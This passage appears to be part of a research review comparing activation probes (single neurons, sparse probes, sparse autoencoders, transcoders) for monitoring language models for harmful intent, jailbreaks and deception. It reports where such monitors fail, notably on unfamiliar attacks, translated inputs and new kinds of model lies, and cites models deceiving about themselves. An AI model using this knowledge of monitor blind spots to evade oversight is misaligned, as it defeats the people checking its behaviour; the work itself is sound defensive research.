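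Cammarata reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models look roughly similar, including very large ones such as Kimi K3. Even if their neurons are about equally understandable, they aren't equally available to a monitor, because a routed expert's neurons have values only at the tokens sent to that expert. In a model with a shared expert, a builder might start with that expert's neurons, which have values at every token.

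### A few neurons or the whole layer

The evidence for picking individual neurons is of little use in judging a probe trained on all the neurons in the MLP's hidden layer. It is hard to find work that trains such a probe to detect deception or harmful intent.

Shone and Dunlap's trained classifiers usually beat the chosen neurons, but this result can't supply the missing evidence, because training on labels alone could give a classifier that advantage whichever site it reads. Combining more neurons would probably help too, but shared errors limit the gain, as they do for probes at several depths. Averaging five neurons that each have an AUROC of 0.80 would give 0.97 if their errors were independent, but only 0.86 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

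A probe on the whole layer could find combinations of neurons that no description mentions, such as neurons that respond to a mismatch between what the model represents as true and what it outputs. It could also fit accidental patterns in the training data. A sparse probe is a middle option between choosing neurons by their descriptions and probing the whole layer. It uses labels to choose a small number of neurons and gives the rest zero weight.

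With sparse probes, the width of the hidden layer might be only a minor handicap. In favorable conditions, the number of examples needed to find $k$ useful inputs among $N$ grows roughly in proportion to $k\ln(N/k)$. For ten neurons out of 14,336, that is about 73, multiplied by a constant that depends on the noise. For a probe that uses every input, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $N$. The advantage of sparse probes depends on the signal being concentrated in a few neurons. Arora and colleagues showed this for verb agreement, but nobody seems to have shown it for deception.

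A builder could test this by training sparse probes on the hidden layer and on the mid-layer stream that feeds it, using the same examples and giving each probe 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 inputs. The builder would then test the probes on kinds of deception left out of training. If a probe on ten neurons did as well as one on the full hidden layer, and better than one on ten coordinates of the stream, the signal would be concentrated in a few neurons, as Goodfire's account suggests. For monitoring, it matters more how the ten-neuron probe compares with an ordinary probe on the entire stream, which most builders already use.

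## Sparse autoencoders as an artificially widened layer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a wide layer to probe, as an alternative to the one inside the MLP block. It rewrites each residual stream vector as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers developed SAEs to find interpretable concepts inside models, and several teams have since trained probes on these longer vectors. Those experiments also test whether an idea from neuroscience, that widening a representation helps a simple readout, applies to language models.

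### The same content in a different form

An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes the long vector $z$ from the stream vector $x$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

JumpReLU keeps an entry unchanged if it exceeds the threshold $\theta$ and otherwise sets it to zero. Another common design, TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Training brings $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping few entries active. Each entry of $z$, called a latent, has its own column in $W_{dec}$, so the SAE represents a stream vector as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

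Gemma-2-9B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, and the SAEs published for it have between 16,384 and about a million latents. In one SAE with 131,072 latents, only about 114 are active on a typical token.

Like the MLP hidden layer, $z$ can't contain information that its input lacks. If $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$, $z$ can't have lost much information. But $z$ represents that information in a different form, which can help a linear probe. In the earlier example, a direction runs from hostile (−2) through neutral (0) to flattering (+2), and no linear probe on it can detect "not neutral". An SAE can give each end its own latent, $z_1 = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_1(x)$ and $z_2 = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_1(-x)$. The decoder recovers all three values exactly as $z_1 - z_2$, while a probe that adds the two latents gets 2 at both ends and 0 in the middle.

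Superposition gives another reason to expect a benefit. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that represents a million concepts, of which 100 are active at a time. Recovering them takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. By these figures, a stream of 4,096 dimensions is wide enough for the nonlinear method but too narrow for the linear one. The figures leave out constant factors, and a monitor needs only one of the million concepts, so they give reason to hope for a benefit but can't be used to predict one.

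### SAE probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran the broadest test of this hope in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They did most of the work on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. For each text, they recorded the residual stream at the last token and ran it through an SAE. They then trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes.

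To judge whether SAE probes added anything, the researchers started with five ordinary methods that read the stream directly, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the options. They called this approach a "quiver of arrows", with the SAE probe as an extra arrow. It prevents the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test set.

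With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance would have fallen slightly. The researchers had expected this, because plentiful data leaves little for a better representation to contribute. They then made the tasks harder in four ways:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result |
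|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped at random | No meaningful gain over logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with test texts translated or otherwise altered | SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression |

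In the last two conditions, validation data would have been a poor guide to the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the stream.

SAEs with more active latents gave better probes, but the total number of latents made little difference. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) report something similar in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, where an SAE with 262,000 latents did worse at detecting spam than one with 16,384. The wider SAE also had fewer latents active per token (259 against 408), which may be why it did worse.

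A latent can be too specific. In one test, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the same texts, its AUROC dropped to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Neuroscientists expect this weakness in very sparse codes, which separate similar inputs well but generalize poorly.

The choice of layer may have disadvantaged the SAEs. All the main experiments used layer 20, where the ordinary methods worked best, and some concepts may have clean latents only at other layers.

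### Harmful intent on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAE probes on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task closer to monitoring. They expected a probe on a few latents to ignore accidental features of the training data and so generalize better to new attacks.

The training set contained 4,046 prompts, some of them with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get past a model's safeguards. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other datasets and used other jailbreaks. Some were harmless but looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question.

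A linear probe on the residual stream at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. No single SAE latent could fit even the training set. Probes on 5 to 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also point to work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

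The stream probe scored almost perfectly, so this experiment could show that an SAE probe was worse but had little chance of showing that it was better. An SAE had also helped improve the stream probe's training data. Among the latents that best separated the classes, the team noticed one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so the team corrected the data before training the final probes.

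To find out whether the SAE had lost information, the team trained a linear probe on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Its AUROC was lower than that of a probe on the original stream, by 0.0018 on familiar test data and 0.048 on unfamiliar data. With the SAE trained further on chat data, the drops were 0.0024 and 0.039. Since $\hat{x}$ is as wide as $x$, the number of inputs can't explain these drops. The SAE apparently discarded or distorted information that mattered little for familiar attacks but more for new ones. A clean test of widening would therefore need to preserve the stream's content better than an SAE does, especially on unfamiliar data, where the drop is largest and which matters most to a monitor.

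### Gains from pooling over tokens

Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI got better results in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, using an SAE with 512,000 latents on GPT-4o. They took each latent's highest value in the text and trained a probe on the 1,000 latents that differed most between classes. With enough training data, this probe detected harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions better than a probe on the residual stream at the last token.

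Their follow-up suggests that the gain came from taking the maximum over tokens, which lets one alarming passage stand out in a long text, rather than from the SAE's nonlinearity. The probe did just as well when it used the encoder's values before the step that sets most of them to zero. At any one token, those values are weighted sums of the stream, so a linear probe can learn nothing new from them. The SAE still helped by supplying useful directions along which to take the maximum. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate of the stream made probes worse, as one would expect if single coordinates mean little.

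A probe can learn such directions itself. On 60 of their tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with probes on the stream's last token. The SAE probes won 2.2% of the time when they also read only the last token, and 19.6% when they used the maximum over tokens. That share fell to 8.7% when the researchers added an attention probe on the stream. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, likewise concludes that the favorable and unfavorable studies need not contradict each other, since they combine tokens differently and use different baselines.

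In two of Tillman and Mossing's four tests on unfamiliar data, SAE probes that took the maximum over tokens still generalized worse than ordinary last-token probes with similar accuracy on familiar data. These results came from training on English and testing on other languages, a problem much like the one with the "living room" latent.

### Deception probes in 2026

More recent work has extended the comparison to deception without changing the verdict. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on Gemma-2-27B at layer 31 of 46, once on the stream and once on an SAE with 131,072 latents. The training data consisted of 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and the tests covered four other kinds of lie. The researchers also estimated how well a probe could do with training data from the same test set. For this, they asked the model whether its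 last response had been deceptive and trained the probe on half of the resulting activations. These are the AUROCs for logistic regression:

| Kind of lie | Stream, other training data | SAE, other training data | Stream, same test set | SAE, same test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
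| Wrong answers to questions on hazardous subjects | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

When the training data came from elsewhere, most of the probes were no better than guessing, so those columns are of little use for comparing the two representations. In the last two columns, which are more informative, the AUROCs differ by at most 0.03. The SAE kept most of the signal but did not make it easier to read. Moustafa and colleagues did no significance tests, so the small differences may be due to chance. A classifier that could multiply pairs of inputs gave no consistent improvement either.

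By contrast, Yoo and Skapars had improved transfer by narrowing a deception probe's input to a few directions.

### Would a better SAE help?

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs gave slightly better probes on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, warns that better reconstruction may not improve results on practical tasks.

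Barin-Pacela and colleagues looked for the cause using artificial data in which they knew the true concepts. SAEs failed when familiar concepts appeared in new combinations, because many of the directions they had learned were wrong. An SAE's encoder has to find the active concepts in a single step. Replacing it with a slower search, run separately for each input, did not eliminate the failures when the search used the SAE's dictionary of learned directions. With the true dictionary, the same search was nearly perfect on new combinations.

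Widening might still help with better dictionaries, and there is a little evidence for this in real models. On Gemma-2-2B, a search with a separately learned dictionary beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets tested. On Pythia-70M, a very small model, it was the only method that learned its representation without labels and beat probes on the raw activations. But no known method learns good dictionaries at the size required for a large model.

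### Finding problems nobody was looking for

Classification with labels may be the wrong use for an SAE. A builder who already has labeled lies can train a probe on them, whereas an SAE can find a signal that nobody thought to label. The question-mark latent is one example. Another is a latent Kantamneni and colleagues found that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels of a well-known grammar dataset. Many of those labels turned out to be wrong.

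Ordinary probes can make such discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same labeling errors with logistic regression. They also ran a probe over 2.8 million tokens and looked at where it scored highest. This exposed a shortcut in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended in a period. An SAE's advantage is that it splits a signal into many parts that researchers can examine one by one.

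Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority after its results, but Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe SAEs as a valuable tool for studying worrying transcripts. Researchers look for latents related to, for example, distress or a model's awareness that someone is testing it, and can then use them as probes on other transcripts. A long transcript can activate millions of latents, so an experimental SAE reads the average of the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation. An AI judge preferred its description of the turn to an ordinary SAE's 77% of the time, but the experimental SAE was worse at picking out the right turn from ten (74% against 95%).

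### Re-encoding and computing

An SAE and an MLP hidden layer are both wide and nonlinear, but an SAE's latents are trained to help reproduce the stream, while an MLP's neurons are trained to add to the stream what helps the model predict text. To do this, the MLP layer often has to work out something that the stream didn't yet represent.

In the earlier example, a lie is the exclusive-or of belief ($a$) and assertion ($b$). If the stream holds just those two numbers, an SAE with one latent for each reconstructs it perfectly. Training then has no reconstruction error left to reduce, yet a linear probe on the latents still can't detect lies. It could if it also read an MLP neuron that multiplies $a$ by $b$. Sparsity can encourage an SAE to learn combinations too, since a single latent for a common pair of concepts can replace two active ones. But this favors pairs that often occur together,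 and a mismatch between belief and assertion is probably not among them.

SAE probes therefore test whether a signal already in the residual stream becomes easier to read in a longer, sparser form. Their failure doesn't show that probes on the MLP's hidden layer would fail, because that layer may contain combinations the MLP has just computed.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) gives a more direct reason to keep the two apart. It covers transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. The researchers ran the same 113 tasks with transcoder features and with the block's own neurons, counting a neuron's positive and negative values as separate features. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes on one neuron averaged an AUROC of 0.883, against 0.843 for one transcoder feature. With 16 inputs, the scores were 0.925 and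 0.911. Neurons scored higher in all nine pairings of model and transcoder. All these scores are somewhat too high, because the researchers chose each task's layer using the test data.

Transcoders did better at detecting specific pairs of words, such as "social security". In Gemma 3 4B, the strongest example for the feature chosen for a word pair contained that pair 75.6% of the time, compared with close to 0% for neurons. Such features might help a monitor detect a particular chemical's name, though a keyword filter could do the same.

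The researchers also trained transcoders twice from different random starting points to see which features recurred. Only about 22,000 of the million features did, roughly the number the MLP layer already had if each of its 10,240 neurons is counted twice. Most of the additional width therefore went to features that depended on the starting point.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that a model's own neurons can be better detectors than a learned dictionary. Their study did not compare neurons with the residual stream, so it does not show that neurons are better than an ordinary probe on the stream. Its tasks also did not include deception. Neurons may share the weakness of the "living room" latent, so a builder who picks a neuron because it responds to English passages about poison should check that it still responds when the request is in French.
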